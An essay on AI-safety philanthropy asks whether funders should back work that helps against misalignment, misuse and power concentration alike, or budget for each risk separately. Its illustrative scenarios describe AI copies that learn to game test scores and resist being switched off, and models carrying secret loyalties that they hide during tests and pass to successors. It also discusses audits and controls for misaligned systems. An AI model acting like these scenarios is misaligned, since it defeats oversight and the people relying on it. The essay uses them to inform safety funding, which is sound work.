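# Should AI risk funders favour work that helps under every view of the risk, or budget for each risk separately?

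## The funder's choice and the three views of AI risk

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing harm on a very large scale. Charitable foundations and individual donors fund much of it, and they disagree about where the harm would come from. Some worry most that people will lose control of AI systems, others that terrorists or criminals will use AI to do terrible damage, and others that a few people will use it to gain power that no one else can check.

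Suppose a foundation has $30 million to spend this year and no settled opinion about which of these dangers is the biggest. Its staff could spend it all on projects that promise to help against whichever danger turns out to be the serious one, such as better protection against the theft of AI models. Or they could set aside $10 million for each danger and fund the best work they can find against that danger alone. Both policies respond to the same uncertainty, but they could produce almost entirely different lists of grants.

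### Three dangers

Misalignment means that AI systems pursue aims their developers and users did not intend, at worst taking control from people. The word also covers small failures. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a misaligned AI simply as one that does not reliably pursue the goals its users or makers want. In an example of the large kind of failure, a company hands most of its research to thousands of copies of one model. Engineers trained the model by rewarding it for passing tests, but it learned an aim closer to "keep the scores high" than to "do what the engineers meant". As long as people check the work closely, both aims lead to the same behaviour. Later the copies write the security software, run the tests and design their own successor, and nobody can check their work any more. Keeping the scores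 high now includes stopping anyone from switching the copies off. A funder who fears this most would probably start with alignment research (training methods that give a system the intended aims), ways of inspecting a model's inner workings, and limits on what a model can do if the training has failed.

Misuse is the risk that people will do serious harm with an AI that does what they ask, for example by using it to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Suppose four people, one of them a half-trained biologist, rent a laboratory to start an epidemic. Without help, they would probably stall at the first failed experiment. With a capable model altered so that it no longer refuses their requests, they could get expert advice each time an experiment failed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warns in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI could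 put biological and cyber weapons within reach of such small groups. A funder who shares that fear would look first at safeguards on models, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, early detection of outbreaks and stronger software defences.

Some of that work has little to do with AI. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a "normal technology" comparable to electricity or the internet. They point out that restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment hinders bioterrorists whether or not they use a chatbot.

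Power concentration is the danger that a small group uses AI to gain political, military or economic power that others cannot check. Hadshar illustrates it with a story about invented companies. In 2029 a firm named Apex AI builds an AI that does AI research as well as human scientists do, and its competitors, some of them Chinese, follow within months. The US government fears that China will overtake it, so it merges all American AI development into one classified project under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analytics and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger that would leave one company with 60 per cent of the computing power behind US AI systems. The council's economic models, which run on Apex's own technology, predict economic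 collapse if the merger fails, and the proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 the executives could seize control openly but have no need to, because their systems draft the proposals, evaluate the options and filter the news.

Nobody in the story stages a coup, which is partly why it is hard to say when anyone should have objected. Someone persuaded by the story might start with training AI systems to obey the law, contracts between AI companies and governments that keep either side from gaining too much influence, and protection for whistleblowers, all of which Hadshar lists. Hadshar adds that only a few dozen people work on the problem.

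### What a view of AI risk amounts to

A person can take all three views seriously at once, as Amodei does. Gizmodo quotes his labels for them as "Autonomy risks," "misuse for destruction," and "misuse for seizing power". In a later essay, Amodei writes that cyber risks are already here, biological risks may come soon, and serious autonomy risks may follow not long after. Hadshar argues for work on power concentration, writing on behalf of an organisation that ranks takeover by power-seeking AI as its top problem.

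A view of AI risk (called a "worldview" in much of the literature) is mostly a judgement about how large each danger is relative to the others and what would reduce it. Two grantmakers can agree that misalignment is the largest danger, and one of them can still fund DNA screening because she thinks another $10 million would barely advance alignment research but would noticeably improve screening.

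Judgements about the size of each risk don't rest on firm numbers either. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis, because there is no class of similar past events, as there is for car accidents, and no precise model, as there is for poker. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and their forecasts often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor are not neutral, since they consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, an incoherent idea. But even a funder who rejects that opinion has no good way to settle whether misalignment is twice as large a danger as misuse or half as large.

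The dangers also affect one another, which makes them harder to weigh separately. Hadshar notes that if people believed AI systems were misaligned, would-be autocrats might hesitate to use them for a power grab, because the systems could turn on them. On that reasoning, progress on alignment would remove an obstacle to power concentration. It is unclear how much this matters in practice.

### Two kinds of work and a fair comparison

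Cross-cutting work, according to its advocates, reduces risk under all three views. Specialised work is chosen by a funder because it is especially effective against one of the three dangers. Many projects fall in between. In an alignment audit, for example, investigators check a model for aims it should not have. Hadshar counts such audits as protection against both AI takeover and power concentration, because they make it harder for both people and AI systems to tamper with a model's objectives. A search that would expose a secret loyalty planted by an executive might also expose one planted by an earlier model. The audit does much less against the four people in the rented laboratory, because a model can be useful to them without having hidden aims.

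A category budget is money that a funder reserves in advance for one danger. The money can go to any type of project that addresses that danger, so the person in charge of a misuse budget could still spend it on cross-cutting work if nothing specialised looked better. The budgets can differ in size.

The simplest version is an equal split, in which the funder divides the money evenly among specialised projects, one for each danger. For the foundation with $30 million, that might mean $10 million each for alignment research, DNA screening and lawyers who work on the contracts between AI companies and governments. The foundation can use this split as a baseline for judging cross-cutting work even if it doesn't think the split is ideal. It is a harder test than doing nothing, or than betting the whole $30 million on a single view that may be wrong, because, like cross-cutting work, it does some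 good whichever danger turns out to be the serious one.

### What "robust" can mean

Advocates of cross-cutting work often call it robust, but the word can mean any of three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a project does no harm under any view, the next is that it does some good under every view, and the strongest is that it does more good than the alternatives under every view.

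Some attractive projects would do harm under at least one view of the risk. Hadshar suggests sharing access to the best AI capabilities widely, whenever this is safe, so that no one gets too far ahead. Someone who mainly fears misuse would worry that this gives more people access to dangerous capabilities, and Hadshar acknowledges that catastrophic misuse would be much less likely if only one actor had them. The same project therefore helps under one view and does harm under another. She says good safeguards might remove this conflict, but then the project depends on the safeguards working. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar conflict over open releases of AI models, which anyone can download and run. They expect such releases to make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but concede that the releases might make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

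They ask policymakers to prefer policies that stay "helpful, or at least not harmful" if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. A grant that achieves nothing would meet that standard. They make a stronger claim for three groups of "no regret" policies, which they expect to help regardless of the future of AI. These include research on AI risks, early warning systems, whistleblower protections and transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems. Hadshar, who takes superintelligence seriously, also recommends transparency and whistleblower protections. Agreement between people who disagree about so much else is some evidence that these policies do good under several views, but it doesn't show how much good they do.

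"No regret" can also mislead a funder by suggesting the most ambitious claim, that no other choice would have done better. In decision theory, regret is the gap between the result someone got and the best one they could have got. A project that helps a little under every view can still leave a lot of regret under all of them if other projects would have helped much more. This matters less for Narayanan and Kapoor's policies, because a government can adopt many of them together, whereas a foundation with $30 million gives up other projects each time it makes a grant.

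A cross-cutting project would probably not do more against misuse per dollar than the best project misuse specialists could devise, but it could still beat the equal split. If misuse is the danger that matters, only $10 million of the equal split goes to work aimed at it, while all $30 million of the cross-cutting money is supposed to help. The cross-cutting work can therefore do more good overall with a weaker effect per dollar. How much weaker depends on the numbers and on whether the specialised projects also help with the other dangers. Strictly, a "robust" project is one that helps, or at least does no harm, under every view considered, which doesn't settle whether it is the best use of the money.

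### Four candidates

There is a serious case for calling four kinds of work cross-cutting. Information security protects AI companies against tampering and theft, especially theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Transparency requirements make developers disclose information such as what their systems can do, how people use them and what safeguards are in place. Evaluation science tries to make evaluations trustworthy. Evaluations are structured tests of what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, or whether its safeguards hold. Better collective judgement means that publics, institutions and decision-makers are better able to form accurate beliefs and act on them, for instance with the help of AI tools for reasoning and coordination.

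Hadshar recommends something from each of the four categories for reducing the risk of power concentration alone, if alignment audits count as evaluations. A funder would need separate arguments that each also helps against misalignment and against misuse, and that they are better than three specialised grants.

### Why the choice matters more in 2026

Much larger sums may soon depend on how donors answer this question. Anthropic went public in the autumn of 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, or $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) also announced a fund that would receive 5 per cent of the company's shares if stockholders approve, and a further 2 per cent,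 at the board's discretion, for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The OpenAI Foundation's 26 per cent stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion in 2025, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*.

It is unclear how much of this money will reach AI safety. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, charities for global health and animal welfare hope for the same money, and Anthropic's own example for its fund is help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. But even a twentieth of the co-founders' pledge would be $5.6 billion. By comparison, Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety and other causes, has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, according to KSL.

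Money on that scale also changes what applicants propose. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofit organisations at Cornell University, told The New Indian Express that nonprofits tend to reorient their programmes "toward where the money is". If the new donors ask for work that helps under every view, they will receive many applications that claim to offer it, whether or not the work has changed. Some of the money also comes with restrictions. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's equity for lobbying or political giving, so anyone who wants to lobby for a transparency law will need another source of funding.

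## The case for funding cross-cutting work first

A funder who can't tell which danger is largest could seek a compromise between the views, or she could estimate the probability of each danger and fund whatever has the highest expected benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor reject both methods in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They advise governments to choose measures that make sense whichever view turns out to be right, and the case for cross-cutting grants rests mainly on the same idea.

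### Acting before anyone has won the argument

Some people see AI as an ordinary technology whose effects will spread over decades, while others expect a superintelligence that may escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise between these views is unlikely to work, because a defence against one set of risks can make the other set worse. If a superintelligence is coming, it seems wise to keep powerful AI in few hands, a policy they call nonproliferation, because a government can watch a handful of companies more easily than thousands. It could do this by licensing developers or prohibiting models that anyone can download, for instance. But if the trouble comes from people using AI for their own ends, the same restrictions help a few companies dominate the market and leave everyone dependent on the same few models. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with the worms that spread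 through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when a flaw in one product left a great many computers vulnerable.

The follow-up essay *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that each view is a complete account of how technology changes society, and that someone who takes pieces from both may end up with "an internally inconsistent hodgepodge". It also says that if its own view is wrong, that view is more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong, which is a reason not to trust the average of the two views much.

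Cost-benefit analysis of AI policy has problems besides the lack of firm probabilities. In a standard analysis, a 10 per cent chance of some harm counts as a tenth of that harm, and the analyst adds up such terms for each option and picks the best total. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody knows even the direction of some effects. A restriction on AI might lower the risk of catastrophe or raise it, so the analyst can't tell whether to add that term or subtract it. The values are in dispute too. Some people count everyone who might ever live, which makes extinction outweigh every other term. It is also unclear how much weight to give a restriction on people's freedom when the government bases it on a belief that reasonable people reject. This concern arose in California, where, in Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many of the scholars who fought the state's AI safety bill did so because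 they thought the government was exceeding its authority.

This is why they fall back on policies that at worst do no harm if their assumptions fail, and that people with very different values can accept. They recommend a broad strategy of resilience, meaning a society's capacity to take a shock and keep working. Suppose thieves steal the weights of a powerful model. If software companies have already used AI to find and repair their own weak points, the theft does less damage, and it matters less whether the thieves are criminals or a foreign government. Resilience appeals to an uncertain funder because she doesn't need to know in advance who will cause the shock.

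Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups, three of which they call "no regret" policies. The first strengthens society in general, through a free press, fair labour markets and the other foundations of democracy. The second builds the ability to understand AI and respond to it, through research, transparency, technical expertise in government, international cooperation and public knowledge of AI. The third consists of direct defences, including incentives for defenders to adopt AI and mandatory reports of harmful incidents.

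The remaining measures promote competition and spread control. They include open releases of models, wide access to AI for defence, and the use of several regulators instead of one. All of them might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously recommend them anyway, and tell governments to be ready to change course. Their own programme is therefore not fully robust, because where the two views of the risk conflict, it relies on theirs being correct.

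The three dangers don't fit this scheme well either. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the major risks, and they group concentration of power with inequality and mass surveillance, among the social harms that matter most if AI is normal. They test their "no regret" policies against two possible futures for AI. A free press fairly clearly makes it harder for a small group to take power unobserved. Its effect on the risk of a laboratory-made epidemic is much less clear, and a funder would have to work out that effect separately for each policy.

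They also welcome compromise in one field, research funding. They want more money for neglected questions, such as how criminals and terrorists actually use AI, and for joint studies by researchers who disagree. That somewhat weakens their argument when a foundation uses it. Laws can conflict in a way that most research grants don't. A foundation can pay for alignment research and DNA screening in the same year without either undoing the other, so for many grants, simply splitting the money is a workable compromise.

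### What two opposing camps agreed on

In April 2025, the same month that "AI as Normal Technology" appeared, another group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and progress accelerates sharply. Readers quickly came to treat the two as opposites. That July, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington, held a workshop attended by Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team, and Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist. They spent two days looking for questions about the near future on which they strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then drafted a statement from his conversations with both sides, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented them. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published it in Asterisk Magazine that November as *Common Ground between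 AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

The six authors agree that nobody has solved alignment and that research on it deserves investment. They expect AI systems to remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss, so they also want controls that would work on a misaligned system. They think no current AI should have autonomous control over nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They want developers to have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to examine models during and at the end of training, and whistleblowers and outside researchers to have more legal protection. They also want governments to employ people who can follow the technology. They consider the spread of AI through the economy generally good, partly because defenders can use it against cyberattacks, but they think rapid advances made in secret by a company would be dangerous.

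This list is impressive because its signatories disagree so widely about when "strong AGI" will arrive. They define it roughly as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best humans. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for it was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Eli Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. If they can all endorse audits and disclosure, a funder can support both without first deciding how fast AI will progress.

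The two camps disagree about how transformative AI will be, but a funder may instead be unsure whether to prioritise misalignment, misuse or power concentration. Someone can expect superintelligence by 2030 and fear a coup more than a misaligned machine, or expect slow progress and worry mostly about bioterrorism. The joint statement covers misalignment well, but it has little on misuse beyond the remark about cyberattacks and nothing on biological weapons. Its warning about secret progress is relevant to power concentration, though the authors base it on the need for oversight and coordination and never mention coups. The agreement is therefore good evidence that these policies make sense under different forecasts of AI progress, but only weak evidence that they help against all three dangers.

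The signatories also did not agree on amounts. They all want alignment research, but Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland think it is extremely important to solve alignment before strong AGI, because they expect other controls to fail against systems much more capable than people. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* camp criticises Narayanan and Kapoor for holding that control without alignment is enough, and for giving low priority to risks that Narayanan and Kapoor label speculative. Both sides would be keeping to the agreement even if one put $20 million of a $30 million budget into alignment and the other put in $2 million.

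The essay in Asterisk Magazine takes no position on open releases of models or on limits to who may build powerful AI, which are the issues on which Narayanan and Kapoor say the views conflict. It also leaves out information security. That doesn't mean that either camp opposes security work, but anyone who calls it cross-cutting needs other support for the claim.

Narayanan and Kapoor also write, in their *guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that shared ground in policy matters more to them than agreement in beliefs. They argue that even measures everyone supports will be very hard to enact, and that if the camps can't enact those together, there is little hope for the far more drastic measures that people worried about imminent superintelligence want. On this reasoning, a funder should back the shared measures first because the rest depend on their success. This would be a good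 reason to begin with transparency laws, for example, but DNA screening doesn't have to wait for them.

### Human coups and AI takeovers

Tom Davidson and colleagues argue for a more specific overlap, between the danger that misaligned AI takes control and the danger that people use AI to seize it. Their report for the research organisation Forethought, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), explains how a head of state, a military official or the chief executive of an AI company could take over a country. Coup leaders have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, but a leader whose AI systems can do those people's work, and obey only him, needs far fewer of them. He could also have a secret loyalty to himself built into a model that helps to design its successors, and each generation could pass it on until it reaches the systems that control military robots.

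The sequence of events is much the same whether the hidden aim belongs to an executive or a misaligned model. AI systems conceal the aim during tests, pass it on to later systems, and gain access to weapons or institutions while few people are checking. Hadshar's argument for alignment audits should therefore also apply to anything else that interrupts this sequence. In the discussion under *AI-enabled coups*, the online post that presented the report, Davidson names other measures that he thinks reduce both risks, including security against tampering with model weights and clear rules for what AI may do in government and the military.

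The overlap depends on whom the security is meant to stop, though. A chief executive can dismiss an auditor or demand a password, so the Forethought report recommends security that holds up against even the company's most senior people. A grant that only helps a company keep out outside hackers would do much less to prevent coups.

Davidson had argued that work on coups is worthwhile, because so few people do it, even if a human takeover is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. A commenter on the post replied that if it is only a tenth as bad, a human takeover might be good news, because it could end the race between AI developers that creates much of the risk of AI takeover. If an AI takeover destroys all the value of the future and a human takeover destroys 10 per cent of it, a human takeover leaves 90 per cent. If no human takes over, the expected value is 100 per cent minus the probability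 of an AI takeover. On these assumptions, preventing a coup makes the future worse in expectation if the probability of an AI takeover is above 10 per cent.

Another participant thought the assumptions were wrong. Someone who attempts a coup has to trust AI systems to carry it out and can't easily have people check them, since most people oppose the plan. If the systems do hand power to the plotter, alignment was probably going well, and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. Successful coups would then mostly replace futures in which nobody took over. The same participant accepted that anyone who considers human takeover much less bad than AI takeover has to check how each measure against coups affects the risk of AI takeover. Audits reduce that risk, but other measures might increase it.

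Davidson agreed that these side effects matter, but he didn't think preventing coups usually makes AI takeover more likely. He argued that developers have more reason to race when one person can win everything. A misaligned AI could also offer ambitious people power in return for influence, as he believes the conquistadors did, and firm limits on power-seeking would prevent such deals. And plotters would do reckless things, like training AI to cheat on audits or carrying out an AI adviser's plan that they don't fully understand.

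He was less sure about transparency, since someone who trusts one particular company to win the race and solve alignment might not want to slow it down, though he thinks no company deserves that trust. He also conceded one outright conflict, guessing that a single centralised AI project would raise the risk of human takeover and lower the risk of misalignment. The Forethought report advises against centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, which is consistent with his guess.

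These arguments are based on reasoning about mechanisms, and they come from people who want more work on coups. They seem persuasive for audits and for security against insiders, where one check can clearly catch both problems. They don't automatically extend to misuse, since Davidson and colleagues, like Hadshar, want to share powerful capabilities widely. For capabilities that are too dangerous to make public, such as weapons development, they suggest giving access to trusted outsiders, such as auditors and government safety institutes. Guardrails look more promising against all three dangers. Companies already train models to refuse harmful requests and monitor how customers use them, and Davidson and colleagues would extend these methods to requests for help with a coup.

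### One policy, different reasons

Shared measures may also be easier to turn into law. A legislator who fears losing control of AI and one who fears that technology companies are becoming too powerful can both vote for the same transparency bill. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without settling why. Courts often work this way, and so did the states behind the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

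Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, apply the idea to AI policy. They address the quarrel between people who focus on present harms, such as biased algorithms, and people who focus on more advanced AI in the future. They argue that such an agreement makes sense when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem can't wait. They see openings in norms for publishing research that others could misuse, regulation of military AI, protection of public debate against disinformation, and limits on technology that lets authorities shape what people see and believe. Someone worried about surveillance today and someone worried that a regime will one day make its values permanent could support the same bill to impose such limits, for different reasons.

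Stix and Maas use historical cases to argue that unity helps experts influence policy. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defence agreed closely on concrete goals and kept in touch with both policymakers and Soviet colleagues, and their work helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, became known in the early 2000s for a public feud over what the technology could do, and missed a chance to influence how governments handled it. A few hand-picked cases can't establish that unity made the difference, but officials who hear rival experts disparage one another may plausibly conclude that they are dealing with interest groups.

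Stix and Maas acknowledge that the partners may not know where their agreement stops, so it can collapse when AI changes and raises a new question. *ai is not normal technology* gives a small example. Its author calls Narayanan and Kapoor's view "deeply wrong" but thinks their policy conclusions may be correct, because an abnormally powerful technology makes it even more urgent not to slow down our defences. But the author also wants the United States and the West to keep control of where AI goes, while Narayanan and Kapoor want more international cooperation. The two sides could campaign together for better defences until they had to decide which countries should get them.

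An early deal can also end a debate that would have led both sides to something better. And people may agree only on a phrase. Stix and Maas consider it the worst outcome if everyone endorses "responsible AI development" but no one commits to a particular safety test, because the disagreement is then hidden and nothing gets done. A funder could check for this by asking the members of a coalition which clauses they want in the bill.

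The political argument applies to work that needs a coalition, but a foundation can fund a new way of inspecting models without allies who have different motives.

### Projects that separate budgets can miss

Foundations that divide their budgets by risk can also miss valuable cross-cutting work. A foundation might have three grant officers, one with a budget for misalignment, one for misuse and one for power concentration. They score proposals on a common scale, by how much good each would do per dollar, and each officer funds only projects that score at least 5 against her own danger. Suppose a proposed system to record how AI companies' staff use their own most powerful models, and flag suspicious activity, scores 4 against each danger. All three officers correctly apply their rules and reject it. If the dangers are equally important, the foundation has rejected a project worth 12 in total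 and may well have funded one that scores 5 against a single danger and nothing against the others.

This is a mistake even without adding the three scores together. Suppose only one of the dangers is real and the foundation doesn't know which. The shared project does 4 units of good whichever it is. A misalignment project that scores 5 does 5 units if misalignment is the real danger and none otherwise, so its expected value is 5 times the probability that it is. It beats the shared project only if that probability is above 80 per cent, and few people who call themselves uncertain are that confident.

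The same invented scores make the equal split look weak. If each score measures the good that $10 million does, and three times the money does three times the good, the foundation with $30 million gets 5 units against each danger from an equal split and 12 from shared work. Shared work would match the split even if it scored only 1.7 against each danger, about a third of what the specialists achieve. This comparison is probably too generous to shared work, because a monitoring system might have no sensible use for more than $3 million, and good specialised projects often help a little with the other dangers.

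The obvious reply is that officers with separate budgets can still fund the project by splitting the cost, as long as they talk to one another. If each pays a third, she gets 4 units for a third of the price, which is equivalent to a score of 12 and far above her threshold.

The three officers may still each wait for someone else to pay. Two of them could split the price and be content, since 4 units for half the price is equivalent to a score of 8. The third would then benefit for free and keep her money for a project of her own. If all three hold back in the hope of this, the project gets no money. A director can prevent that within one foundation, but nobody has the authority to do so across independent foundations. Two of the officers may also never hear of the proposal, because the applicant sent it to the misuse programme, whose officer rejected it. A foundation could prevent much of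 this without giving cross-cutting work first claim on its money, by requiring officers to pass on any rejected proposal that might reduce the danger a colleague works on.

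## The case for a separate budget for each risk

The three officers were wrong to turn down the monitoring system only because its invented scores were nearly as high as a specialist's. If it had scored 1.5 against each danger instead of 4, they would have been right, and the foundation would have done more good with an equal split. The case for separate budgets therefore starts from the claim that specialised work is often several times as effective against its own danger as any cross-cutting work.

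### Work that has no substitute

Nobody has measured this difference for real projects. The best reason to expect it to be large is that each danger has its own weak points, and a specialist can look for the cheapest one to target. Model safeguards, transparency laws and better evaluations might all make it harder for the four people in the rented laboratory to get expert advice. But none of these helps once a virus is spreading, or if the group manages with textbooks and an old model that anyone can download. Masks, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps would help in both cases.

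Coefficient Giving reports that Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who works on biosecurity there, argues that putting such simple equipment everywhere could remove the vast majority of existential biological risk (the risk of an epidemic that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects). He is arguing for his own field, and no foundation could equip every building. But $10 million could pay for trials, or for work on building standards that would lead others to buy the equipment. If he is even half right, this spending might do more against an engineered epidemic than $30 million spent on making AI models safer.

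Cross-cutting work can't solve some problems, however much funders spend on it. Good security can stop thieves from copying a misaligned model, an evaluation might reveal the model's aims, and a transparency law might force its developer to admit the problem, but someone still has to find out how to train a model with the intended aims. Likewise, people need vaccines if an epidemic starts, and better AI audits can't make up for the lack of a stockpile.

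Military AI is a less obvious case. Hadshar describes armed forces whose AI systems learn to obey a head of state instead of the law, so that he could use them in a coup. Information security wouldn't fix this, and it might make things worse by stopping anyone from interfering with a system that works as its designers intended. The remedy is a rule about whose orders the system may follow and when it must refuse. A funder who wants such a rule needs lawyers and people who know how armies buy equipment.

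A shared fund could pay for all of these things, so this doesn't prove that each danger needs its own budget. A project can also be necessary without being this foundation's job, since governments buy vaccines too. But a shared fund causes problems if it requires every applicant to show benefits under all three views. Someone who works on alignment theory then has to invent a benefit against bioterrorism or apply elsewhere. With a separate misalignment budget, they don't have to invent one.

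### Staff who know the field

A programme officer who works on one risk all year learns which laboratories do good work and which ideas have already failed. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), saw a huge benefit in having one full-time staff member for each cause, with one to three colleagues who follow it closely enough to give informed feedback. He thought further staff would usually add much less.

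A general fund without such people tends to stay within its team's expertise. In 2026 EA Funds, which runs several pooled charitable funds, announced a Transformative AI Fund for technical safety and governance. The fund will support biosecurity only where it involves AI, partly because its team has limited expertise in other biosecurity work. That limit is sensible for a small team, but it would probably rule out the air filters, and a donor who relied on the fund to address misuse might never hear about them.

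Expertise matters more when decisions are fast. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, the organisation approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an AI safety institute. This process seems reasonable if those two people know the field well, but if neither does, nobody else is likely to catch a mistake.

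Work on power concentration is especially easy to get wrong. Hadshar warns that stricter government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for executives to seize power and easier for officials. Research that explains in detail how a small group could take over might also give such a group ideas. She recommends work that is hard to misuse, such as transparency measures and alignment audits. So a specialist in this risk may well fund projects that others call cross-cutting, but would choose them after asking how each could go wrong.

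A separate budget for each risk also makes it easier to judge what the money achieved. A misuse officer can promise that within three years most companies that sell synthetic DNA will screen their orders, and an outsider can check whether they do. An officer for power concentration might promise that two leading AI companies will let independent experts search their models for secret loyalties. The manager of a cross-cutting programme is harder to hold to account, because no result would count as failure. If the transparency law she paid for never exposes a misaligned model, she can reply, perhaps truthfully, that it protected whistleblowers, and if no whistleblower comes forward, that it educated the public.

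Specialists' promises have limits too. The share of DNA orders that are screened could rise while attackers buy from companies that don't screen. Karnofsky acknowledges that efforts against global catastrophes tend to give little feedback along the way, whoever runs them. A shared fund can also report on its work in detail. EA Funds plans quarterly reports that break down its grants by cause and explain some of them, and it asks donors to judge it by those reports. If a shared fund reported in the same way on misalignment, misuse and power concentration, its donors would get a good part of the benefit without dividing the money.

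### When "cross-cutting" comes to mean misalignment

Suppose the manager of a shared fund thinks that misalignment makes up 80 per cent of the risk from AI, and misuse and power concentration 10 per cent each. She scores every proposal against each danger and weights the scores by these percentages. A new way of inspecting models scores 6 against misalignment and 1 against each of the others, which gives it a weighted score of 5. A monitoring system scores 4 against all three, so its weighted score is 4. She funds the inspection method and can honestly call it cross-cutting, because it helps at least a little with every danger. If she had weighted the dangers equally, the monitoring system would have scored higher, with 4 against about 2.7.

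Her decision is right if her percentages are right. But the foundation gave money to a shared fund because it didn't know the percentages, and it has ended up with one person's bet on misalignment. The fund's focus on misalignment can then grow without anyone intending it, because applicants write more proposals like the ones that succeed, and the fund finds most of its job candidates among the people it already supports.

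If this happens in practice, we should expect dangers that few grantmakers put first to be short of people and money. Power concentration is one example. Hadshar counted a few dozen people working on it, only some of them full-time. As of September 2025, the only public grant round she knew of was worth $4 million, although more money was available privately. In the same year, Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field.

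We would expect these figures if funders had followed a single view of the risk, but there are other explanations. The problem is a new field of study, and the Forethought report on AI-enabled coups only came out in April 2025. Hadshar advises most people just to keep the risk in mind for now, because clumsy efforts could backfire. Her count may also leave out people who reduce the risk without describing their work that way, such as security engineers at AI companies.

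It also depends on how broadly one defines the field. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026), Smith asked the chief executive, Alexander Berger, about the criticism that funders like Coefficient Giving neglect American democracy. Berger replied that Coefficient Giving spends money on the problem, but doesn't spend more partly because it is "not as neglected" as others. New money is also available for AI and democracy. According to Granted AI (2026), a grant-writing service, a coalition called Humanity AI has $500 million for work on AI's effects on society, and none of its first grants went to technical safety organisations.

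Berger is probably right about democracy in general. Hadshar makes the same distinction, noting that many people in government, law and universities work against ordinary concentrations of power. But a lawyer who defends voting rights is unlikely to look for a secret loyalty in a military AI system. If a fund has one budget line for "democracy" and another for "AI safety", each grantmaker could reasonably assume that the other is funding that search. The narrow problem can therefore be neglected while the broad one has plenty of money, which is a reason to give the narrow one its own budget.

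A separate budget for one risk can also bring new people into the field. In its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, Longview Philanthropy asks for work on topics including secret loyalties, oversight of AI in government, misuse of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The programme officer explains in *New RFP on extreme power concentration* that the request has two parts, one for new organisations and teams and one for individuals who want to develop or change their skills to work on the problem. Longview is paying to make the field larger. A fund that waits for good applications would have little to choose from in a field with a few dozen people.

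A budget's name doesn't determine what it funds, though. Future of Life Institute's *Mitigate AI-driven power concentration* lists one project that will review laws and programmes on AI-based mass surveillance. Another will build a system that lets data owners keep control of their data and get paid when AI uses it. The second project might weaken the largest AI companies a little, but that falls far short of preventing a coup.

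### Earmarks and mixed panels

A defender of shared funds could accept all this and still reject separate budgets, because a shared fund could include people with different views on its panel or reserve part of its money for the risk the majority cares least about. Jaan Tallinn, an investor and one of the larger donors in AI safety, has funded something close to a trial of this.

Since 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund has had two special panels beside its main one, one focused on freedom and the other on fairness. Its *S-Process Tracks* (2026) explains that a consensus can leave out values that mostly one political side champions, even if everyone would benefit from them. The fund therefore chose reviewers who believe strongly in each value. The freedom panel is the closest to a budget for power concentration, since its stated purpose includes avoiding "concentrations of authority".

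The reviewers estimate how much good each additional dollar to each applicant would do. Tallinn decides how much weight to give each reviewer, and software turns the estimates and weights into recommended grants. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the round totalled $34.33 million. The fund had expected the freedom and fairness panels to recommend between $2 million and $4 million each, but the freedom panel recommended $13.99 million and the fairness panel $1.8 million.

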